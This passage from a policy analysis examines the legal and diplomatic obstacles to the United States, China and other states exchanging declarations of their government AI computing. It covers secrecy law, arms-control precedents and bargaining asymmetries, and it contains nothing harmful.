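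In 2011 an American official told the researcher Hans Kristensen that all New START exchanges were classified and that even general numbers might not be released, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data Exchange* (2011). Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Where is the New START data* (2011) pointed out that the treaty did not require that much secrecy about a country's own forces. The United States later released totals.

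The Chemical Weapons Convention required more from American law, because inspectors would also enter private property. The implementing act of 1998 lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security (the U.S. Code). The convention has no such exception, so a president who refused a challenge inspection on those grounds would probably break the treaty while obeying American law. But the exception covers only inspections, so it does not allow the government to leave a weapons depot out of the declaration.

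The American version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol lets the United States exclude activities of "direct national security significance", along with the locations and information associated with them, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004). The United States alone decides what qualifies, and the Defense Department planned to exclude all its facilities.

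Congress then turned this option into a prohibition. A 2006 law bars the government from declaring under the protocol any Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. A president who decided that declaring such a site would be harmless would have to ask Congress to change the law.

The exclusion did little damage to the protocol's purpose. The United States joined voluntarily, as Congress noted in the U.S. Code's *Findings*, to encourage states without nuclear weapons to accept the same inspections. Everyone knew it had a nuclear arsenal, so inspectors had little to discover there. An AI register would be different, because the other parties would join largely to learn about American and Chinese government computing. The same exclusion would remove the army data center and the NSA hall from the list, and probably El Capitan too.

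The Senate also wanted control over later additions. Before declaring a new location in most categories, the president had to notify Congress and certify that the declaration would not harm national security. Congress then had 60 days to disapprove by joint resolution. Scher and colleagues want a new register every 90 days. If Congress kept its 60-day review, a data center that opened less than two months before an update would miss that update and might not appear in the register for almost five months.

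### Rented halls and private property

The company that owns the air force's rented hall may be unable to declare it. Executive Order 13526 covers information produced for the government or under its control, so the contract itself can be classified, and contractors who reveal classified information face penalties. Procurement rules also let an agency skip public notice of a contract if the notice would compromise national security. The air force would therefore have to authorize the company's declaration or make the declaration itself.

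Cloud companies also have trade secrets, and a federal official who reveals them without legal authority commits a crime. A treaty or statute could provide that authority, but a political commitment could not. For new contracts, it is easier to have the company agree in advance to declarations and visits. The government could add similar terms to existing contracts if the company consented, probably for a price.

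The chemical weapons act is an existing model for inspections. Under the U.S. Code, the government must notify the owner and the person in charge of the premises and seek consent before an inspection. For a challenge inspection without consent, it needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. A state that suspected a secret cluster might have to reveal how it knew about the building to satisfy an American judge.

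The act generally bars inspectors from seeing pricing, personnel, research and sales data, though they may see data on shipments. An AI law could copy most of this list, since inspectors can count chips without knowing what customers pay. It would need an exception for customers' names if the agreement required users as well as owners to declare chips.

Military secrets can also be kept in buildings the military does not control. The Senate report on the Additional Protocol cites an estimate that more than 500 laboratories, universities and commercial sites open to inspection might do work for the Defense Department. The department expected to check some of them for security risks before inspectors came, at $80,000 to $400,000 per site. The Congressional Budget Office assumed 25 to 50 checks a year, so checking all 500 would take 10 to 20 years. Cloud companies have fewer large sites, but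 many customers share each building, and the company may not be allowed to tell inspectors which racks are secret.

### Treaty, statute or political commitment

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010, but it rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. Senate approval is not always enough to bring an agreement into force. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, the Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol entered into force in January 2009. A government that replaced its chips every four years would have done so twice in that time.

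Implementing laws matter most for private sites. The United States could declare its chemical weapons stockpile soon after joining the convention in 1997, but it did not submit full declarations for its chemical industry until 2000, because the government first needed a law and regulations to make companies report. A register of chips might face the same delay, and the government's own sites could be ready to declare first, even though they are more sensitive.

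In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress give their approval by ordinary majorities, although the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms this way. This route suits a register of chips because one act could approve the agreement, give inspectors access to company sites and amend the Atomic Energy Act. Senators may object because the Senate has repeatedly declared that significant limits on American forces should be set by treaty. A statute requires either a treaty or further legislation for such limits. That requirement would apply to a cap on military computing, but probably not to a declaration that left every government free to buy more chips.

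A political commitment is the fastest way for the United States to begin making declarations. American governments have supplied data on their forces under the Vienna Document without a Senate vote, and a president could send China a confidential list of military sites in the same way. This arrangement would fit the early stage in the draft by Scher and colleagues, in which Washington and Beijing exchange information once a year. But a later president could end the exchange immediately, the government would depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily, and it still could not share Restricted Data.

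Congress could still have a role. Since 2023, the executive branch has had to report some important nonbinding agreements to Congress, and it can send classified ones to the relevant committees in secret. Congress can also demand a bigger role, as it did in 2015 when it required a review period for the nuclear deal with Iran.

### China, Europe and Russia

China's revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 2024, covers national defense and the activities of the armed forces, so a list of military data centers would almost certainly be secret. The revision also requires agencies to guard against leaks from combining separate pieces of data, similar to the American rule on compilations. Agencies may give state secrets to foreigners if they follow government rules. The Data Security Law of 2021 leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

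The Standing Committee of China's legislature would ratify a treaty, but the party leadership would make the decision. Chinese secrecy law would do little to stop Xi from disclosing a list, but it would strongly discourage anyone below him from offering one. Many of the detailed rules are not public, which would also make it harder for other states to tell whether a Chinese objection reflected a legal obstacle or a negotiating position.

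Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. The article does not forbid disclosure. It also limits only duties under EU law, so a country that ratified a separate AI treaty could not use it to avoid its obligations to China or the United States. It would matter more if the EU joined the agreement and collected the declarations itself. France could then refuse to tell the EU about a military cluster, although EU courts expect governments to justify such claims.

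In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 punishes disclosures made without lawful authority, but ministers can authorize an exchange of information. The government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the House of Commons can block ratification repeatedly. Parliament would have to pass a separate act to let inspectors enter private premises. Britain would also have to ask the US government before declaring details of computing that the two countries' intelligence agencies share.

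Russia's 1993 law on state secrets allows the government to transfer them to another state after a commission has given its opinion. Arms control treaties must be ratified by federal law. Neither rule prevented Russia from supplying START data for years. In 2023, another law suspended the treaty within days of President Vladimir Putin's announcement.

### The 2026 bills and an American inventory

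The United States could prepare a declaration more easily if a law already required agencies to count their chips. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. These powers apply to developers and their models, and none would produce an inventory of the government's own computing.

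Earlier rules have the same gap. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report the location and computing power of large clusters. The threshold was equivalent to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the type of arithmetic. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Civilian agencies publish lists of how they use AI, but these lists don't count chips, and the 2020 order that introduced them excluded defense and national security systems.

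A president could order a classified inventory without waiting for Congress. The inventory would be useful even if the United States never signed an agreement, since officials can't judge what a declaration would reveal until they know what the government has.

### Legal bars and policy choices

| Obstacle | What would remove it | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Classified location or capacity of a site | The president's direction or the originating agency's consent | Policy choice |
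| National Disclosure Policy | An exception or a new policy from the executive branch | Policy choice |
| Protection of NSA activities and intelligence sources | Authorized disclosure; clear wording from Congress if the duty is to be binding | Mostly policy choice |
| Restricted Data for another state | A treaty, a presidential determination and 60 days before Congress | Legal bar with an exception |
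| Restricted Data for an international agency | Probably a new law | Legal bar |
| Company secrets and entry to private premises | The company's consent, or a law and sometimes a warrant | Legal bar without consent |
| Exclusions in the Additional Protocol and the chemical weapons act | Nothing, because they do not apply to AI | Precedent only |

The president could probably hand over the entries for the army data center, the NSA hall and El Capitan without any new law, if those entries gave only location and capacity. Whether the president could do the same for the rented hall would depend on the air force's contract. Congress would have to act if the agreement gave inspectors powers over private property, extended to weapons data or limited how many chips the armed forces may have.

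A president might still seek a treaty so that the duty to declare would outlast one administration. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators could demand the same national-security exclusion that the Senate accepted for the Additional Protocol. The treaty might therefore produce a shorter list of declared computing than the president could have sent to Beijing without the Senate.

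## Bargaining when one side has far more computing than the other

Even if a president could lawfully send Beijing a list of American military data centers, the White House would want a Chinese list in return. The two lists could cover the same items and still differ greatly in value, because the value of a disclosure depends on what the other side already knew.

### The same form at different prices

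In a hypothetical case, state A has 75 units of computing and state B has 15. A's companies report to investors and its newspapers write about data centers, so B already knows that A has between 70 and 80 units. B is secretive, so A knows only that B has between 10 and 30.

If the two exchange exact figures, A's estimate of B narrows by 20 units and B's estimate of A by only 10. The difference is greater in ratios, which military planners care about. Before the exchange, A knows only that it has between 2.5 and 7.5 times as much computing as B, while B can already work out that the ratio is between 4.7 and 5.3. Afterward, both know that it is five. A can then stop preparing for a rival with 30 units, but B has learned almost nothing.

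B gives up more in this exchange, though it may still gain from it. If A was expanding its forces to match the 30 units it imagined B had, B's truthful declaration of 15 might persuade A to slow down. But if fear of those 30 units was keeping A cautious, B loses a deterrent it had without building the extra units.

The result reverses if the two sides declare only their government computing. Suppose A's agencies rent much of their computing from companies, so B can't tell whether A's government uses 5 units or 35. Suppose also that A has watched B's military bases with satellites and spies for years, and estimates B's government computing at 4 to 6 units.

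| Figure exchanged | What the other side knew | Exact figure | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's total | 70 to 80 | 75 | 10 units |
| B's total | 10 to 30 | 15 | 20 units |
| A's state compute | 5 to 35 | 20 | 30 units |
| B's state compute | 4 to 6 | 5 | 2 units |

The United States probably resembles A in both respects. Outsiders can estimate its national total fairly well, but they know little about the classified share, much of which may sit in commercial clouds. China would therefore lose more by declaring national totals, while the United States could lose more by declaring state compute, depending on how much American intelligence already knows about Chinese military sites. We expect each government to propose the version under which it would lose less and to describe it as equal treatment.

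In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. Moscow turned it down. The terms were the same for both sides, but according to War on the Rocks, the plan would have given the Americans a large intelligence gain at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding relative weakness.

### How much openness a deal needs, and how much it can bear

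*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation for refusals of this kind. States could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, yet they seldom do. A state could prove it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go everywhere, but that access would also expose weaknesses, which the other side may exploit.

In their model, state A monitors and state B may secretly arm. B stays honest if it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the condition is roughly

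[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war, G is what B gains if it succeeds in arming, and k is the cost of trying. B loses its reward if A catches it. B also loses the reward if it succeeds, because new weapons are assumed to become obvious soon.

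With invented values of 20% for λ, 10 for S, 30 for G and 1 for k, the left side is 2 + 8τ and the right side is 5, so A must detect cheating at least 37.5% of the time. If successful cheating were worth 45 to B instead of 30, A would need to detect it at least 75% of the time. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the security requirement. As B opens up, A learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race, and at some point A would do better by using that knowledge than by keeping the deal. Suppose that point comes when monitoring is good enough to catch 60% of cheating. A deal is then possible in the case that needs 38%, but not in the one that needs 75%. Coe and Vaynman show that if openness did B no harm, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat.

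Between the world wars, the British government opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because the navy's stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. One minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Besides its enemies, the government worried about France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany and might have stopped believing it. A country whose allies count on its military AI could have the same reason to keep a low computing figure secret.

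Iraq's experience shows that a state may resist disclosure for reasons other than hiding weapons. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. Inspections there could have helped the United States overthrow him, which it was trying to do. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. If China declined to list its military clusters, other states could easily make the same mistake.

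A government that refuses to declare how much computing it has could have very little or a great deal. A state with a large holding has a reason to boast of it, but Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that states sometimes hide strength so that a rival doesn't prepare for it.

How hard it is to reach an agreement on computing depends on the size of the cluster. Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be worst for things that are small, look like civilian equipment, and sit on military bases next to other secrets. A modest army cluster meets all three conditions. A very large data center is more like a battleship, which took years to build in an open yard, so the interwar naval treaties could limit battleships without inspections. Governments may therefore find it much easier to agree on declaring their largest sites, because each side can already see most of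 what the other would declare.

### Warning as a cheaper bargain than a limit

Coe and Vaynman wrote about limits on arms. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies their argument to AI and considers a case in which the United States and China want only to avoid being surprised. Each would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it, but neither would have to limit what it built.

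States that want only warning can probably manage with less disclosure than states that want a limit. Coe and Vaynman reason that a deal needs less monitoring when a cheater has less to gain, and they note that an agreement allowing a country 100 nuclear weapons needs looser checks than one allowing none. Under a warning agreement, a government can train a larger model as long as it declares it, so cheating gains it only surprise, although surprise could matter a lot in a fast race.

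The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because Daley's example is deliberately demanding. The example would still require tamper-evident records from laboratories and cloud companies, comparisons with chip inventories, and managed access when something looked wrong. A monitor could learn from such data how quickly a state can mobilize its computing, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities do national-security work. A yearly declaration of hardware would reveal less but give less warning.

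Reciprocal warning also appeals more to the side that is behind. Daley argues that a side that expects its lead to last has no reason to tell its rival what is coming. Such an exchange is plausible only while neither side can be sure that a lead will last. The larger power is more likely to refuse it, even though its computing total is already well known.

Daley expects the bargaining to become a vicious circle. A government that fears espionage hands over less data, which leaves the other side with more doubts. Opponents of the deal at home cite those doubts to demand more intrusive checks, which raise the fear of espionage again. Better AI analysis can speed this up, because an analyst who can spot a prohibited run in a stream of records can also extract secrets from the same records, perhaps years later. Daley's remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitored side can verify what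 the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley says it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

### Troop numbers in Vienna

A dispute over baseline figures can block an agreement for years. In 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on reducing their forces in Central Europe. The two sides came to accept a common ceiling of 700,000 ground troops each as the goal. In 1976 the Pact said it had about 805,000 ground troops in the area. NATO's estimate was roughly 960,000, more than 150,000 higher.

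Because of the ceiling, the gap between the two counts affected how many soldiers the Pact would have to withdraw. It would withdraw about 105,000 by its own count, but about 260,000 by NATO's. NATO would withdraw about 90,000 in either case. Western governments would not base reductions on a figure they didn't believe, and Eastern governments would not accept a count that included soldiers they said they didn't have. NATO asked for a breakdown that would show where the counts differed, but the Pact would not give enough detail to settle the question. Some of the difference may have come from definitions, since soldiers in Eastern armies did jobs that civilians did in the West.

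In December 1985 NATO stopped insisting on agreed figures before the first reductions and asked for 30 inspections a year instead. The talks still ended in February 1989 without a treaty. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe followed within two years and included listings by unit and inspections, but by then the Soviet leadership wanted large cuts.

In the Vienna case, the secretive side was also the larger one, whereas between the United States and China, the side with less computing is the more secretive. But the quarrel could easily recur under a cap on military computing, since American and Chinese analysts would count rented, idle and old chips differently. Exchanging figures without a cap would avoid most of it. Nobody would have to scrap anything as a result, so each side could receive the other's figure without endorsing it, as the parties to New START did.

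### Three inspections or seven

The choice between three and seven inspections in the test-ban talks of 1963 depended on whether one feared a single secret test or a whole series. Suppose that instruments recorded 50 tremors a year in the Soviet Union that might be earthquakes or nuclear tests, and that inspectors chose at random which to visit. If one of the 50 was a secret test, three inspections would find it 6% of the time and seven would find it 14% of the time, so neither number was much use. If ten were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50% with three inspections and 81% with seven.

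Each inspection would also have revealed more about the Soviet Union than about the United States. American territory was already fairly open, so Soviet inspectors would have learned little there that they couldn't learn otherwise. American inspectors would have travelled through a closed country that had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared a few years earlier. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote in his memoirs that he had worried about inspectors discovering how weak his country was.

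A misunderstanding made compromise harder. Khrushchev offered two or three inspections in December 1962 because he believed an American negotiator had said that would be enough. President John F. Kennedy replied that the American figure was eight to ten, and later came down to seven. Khrushchev, who had already persuaded reluctant colleagues to accept three, felt cheated.

American opponents of a test ban also made agreement harder to reach. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, though nobody knew how practical this was. Daley describes how critics chose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treated any remaining doubt as a reason to reject the ban. Critics of a computing declaration could do the same with hidden clusters, since there will always be some size below which nobody can rule them out.

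### China's reasons for nuclear secrecy

China has never joined a treaty that requires it to declare its nuclear forces. It had about 600 warheads in early 2025, while the United States had about 3,700 in its military stockpile. The two countries' shares of AI computing have a similar ratio, so China's arguments about warheads are the best available guide to what it might say about chips.

Chinese officials say that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals have a special responsibility to cut first, and that China keeps only the minimum it needs for its security. They consider openness about intentions more important than openness about numbers, and point to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. They also say that how open each country is should depend on its own security situation. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would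 gladly join talks with the United States and Russia the next day if Washington cut its arsenal to China's level, but added that everyone knew this would not happen.

Chinese scholars add a military argument, that a small force can survive a first strike only if the attacker doesn't know where all of it is. If an attacker can destroy five sites, a country that lists 30 loses a sixth of them, while one that lists five loses them all. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger similarly argues that monitoring would be harder to combine with security for possible nuclear rivals in South Asia and the Middle East because their forces are relatively small.

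China could make some of the same arguments about computing. It could say that the country with most of the world's chips should disclose or limit them first, and that listing military sites is more dangerous for the side with fewer of them. But no-first-use has no obvious equivalent for data centers, which do many ordinary jobs every day. The argument about survival is also weaker, since a large data center can't be hidden from satellites for long. China's nuclear arsenal has also grown quickly while its officials continued to describe it as minimal, so the United States might reasonably doubt that China would become more open about computing as it caught up.

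### What the two sides could trade

The two sides can disclose in stages, starting with the side that loses less by it. In the invented example, A could publish its exact total of 75 and lose almost nothing, since B already knew it to within five units. B could answer with a narrower range for its own total, perhaps 10 to 20. A might then reveal its state compute, which B badly wants to know, in return for B's exact total. A would risk B taking that figure and then withholding its own total. A sealed declaration would help a little, because B would have to commit to a number before seeing A's, but B could still refuse to open it.

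The two could also declare only clusters above a size threshold. If B's army has mostly small clusters and A's has large ones, a high threshold would exempt more of B's computing than A's. B would reveal even less if the threshold were near the size that satellites can detect, because its declarations would mostly confirm what A could find for itself. The drawback is that A would learn little that it needed, which is usually true of the disclosures a secretive state makes most easily.

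The way negotiators define ranges determines who benefits, even when both sides follow the same rule. Suppose each side may declare its total as a range of plus or minus 20%. A then declares 60 to 90 units, which is vaguer than what B already knew, so A gives up nothing. B declares 12 to 18, which is much more precise than A's earlier estimate. If every range must instead be ten units wide, A declares 70 to 80 and B might declare 10 to 20. B gives up less, though A still learns more than B does. A state with a small holding should therefore ask for ranges of fixed width.

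An agreement could also require different details at different kinds of site. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear deal with Iran provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They defend this because Iran would hardly have accepted a deal that gave its enemies targeting information. In the 1980s, negotiators of the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave up on inspections anywhere at any time and settled for access to one Soviet factory, with a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of other missiles. For computing, both sides might list civilian sites in full and give only a total for military ones.

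In principle, a neutral body could remove the conflict between openness and security by holding the details and reporting only whether each side had complied. But Coe and Vaynman recount that the CIA penetrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, and China would remember that.

Access to technology is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer. China can buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a license, but nothing more advanced. Washington could license better chips for sites that China declares and opens to checks. This may not give Washington much leverage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne). Bessent also called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and selling better chips would shrink that lead. Imported chips at declared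 civilian sites might also free Chinese-made ones for undeclared military use.

Access to rented computing would be easier to withdraw than chips, which the United States can't recall once it has sold them. The Commerce Department could relax its new curbs on Chinese use of overseas data centers if the data centers report their customers. If China stopped making declarations, the United States could end the access within days. However, the Chinese army would not run secret work on servers that Americans can monitor, so the United States would learn mainly about civilian computing.

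### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing are not yet discussing trades like these in public. During President Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that the last official AI dialogue was in May 2024 and calls for practical cooperation alongside competition.

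American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national-security threats before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. At the summit, the two sides agreed on a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The governments published nearly identical sentences about the agreement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The American version uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese version uses "AI".

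Neither version defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kinds of notifications each side would give. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift toward global governance (Stan). A private exchange between the two governments would fit that position more easily than a register at an international agency.

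Bessent said in November that the US-China AI dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then reached an understanding on human control of military AI in Shenzhen on November 19, and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A promise of human control doesn't depend on how many chips each army has, and a list of chips would not help anyone check whether it is kept.

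We know of no public account of these talks, American or Chinese, that mentions exchanging data on chips or data centers, though officials may have raised the subject privately. The incident channel could still be useful, because the United States and the Soviet Union built up their nuclear data exchange in a similar way. They agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and first used the centers to pass on notices of missile launches. They soon used them for treaty data as well, since a secure link with trained staff already existed.

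Experts could also begin work that reveals neither side's secrets, such as testing counting rules on an invented country or on commercial data centers. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) proposes an exchange between verification experts and recommends preparing the technical work even while a political opening seems unlikely. Daley cites the precedent of an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing methods for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests, but warns that there would not be that much time for AI.

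### Countries that host foreign data centers

A bargain between Washington and Beijing would also involve countries where foreign companies keep their chips. We know of no host government that has said publicly whether it would declare computing reserved for a foreign state, so we have to infer their positions from the arrangements they have made.

Several hosts have accepted American conditions to get chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States on a campus of up to 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing, and promised to protect the technology from diversion. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export or tranship advanced American AI chips. Both governments have accepted some tracking of hardware, but they did so for the United States, their supplier, and neither promised to share the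 results with China.

The United States requires inventory logs from some foreign data centers, so it already knows a good deal about sites in third countries, while China has to guess. If those countries had to declare every large site to both powers, China would learn more than the United States. Washington might object, especially if the American military used some of the sites, and it could threaten to withhold chips from a host country that disclosed too much.

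Other hosts have promised not to inspect foreign governments' data centers. Estonia keeps copies of important government data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments run data centers on its territory under their own laws. Estonia's site stores backups and isn't an AI cluster, but a foreign government could reserve AI chips on the same terms. The host could then declare the building and its power supply, but only the foreign government could say how many chips were inside.

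Since the 2026 attacks on commercial data centers in the Gulf, hosts also have good safety reasons to ask whether any of their tenants work for a foreign army, and to keep the answer off any list that the army's enemies can read. Declaring each site's capacity but not its tenants would suit most hosts. The tenant's own government would then be left to declare any military use, and the host would have no way to confirm what that government declared.
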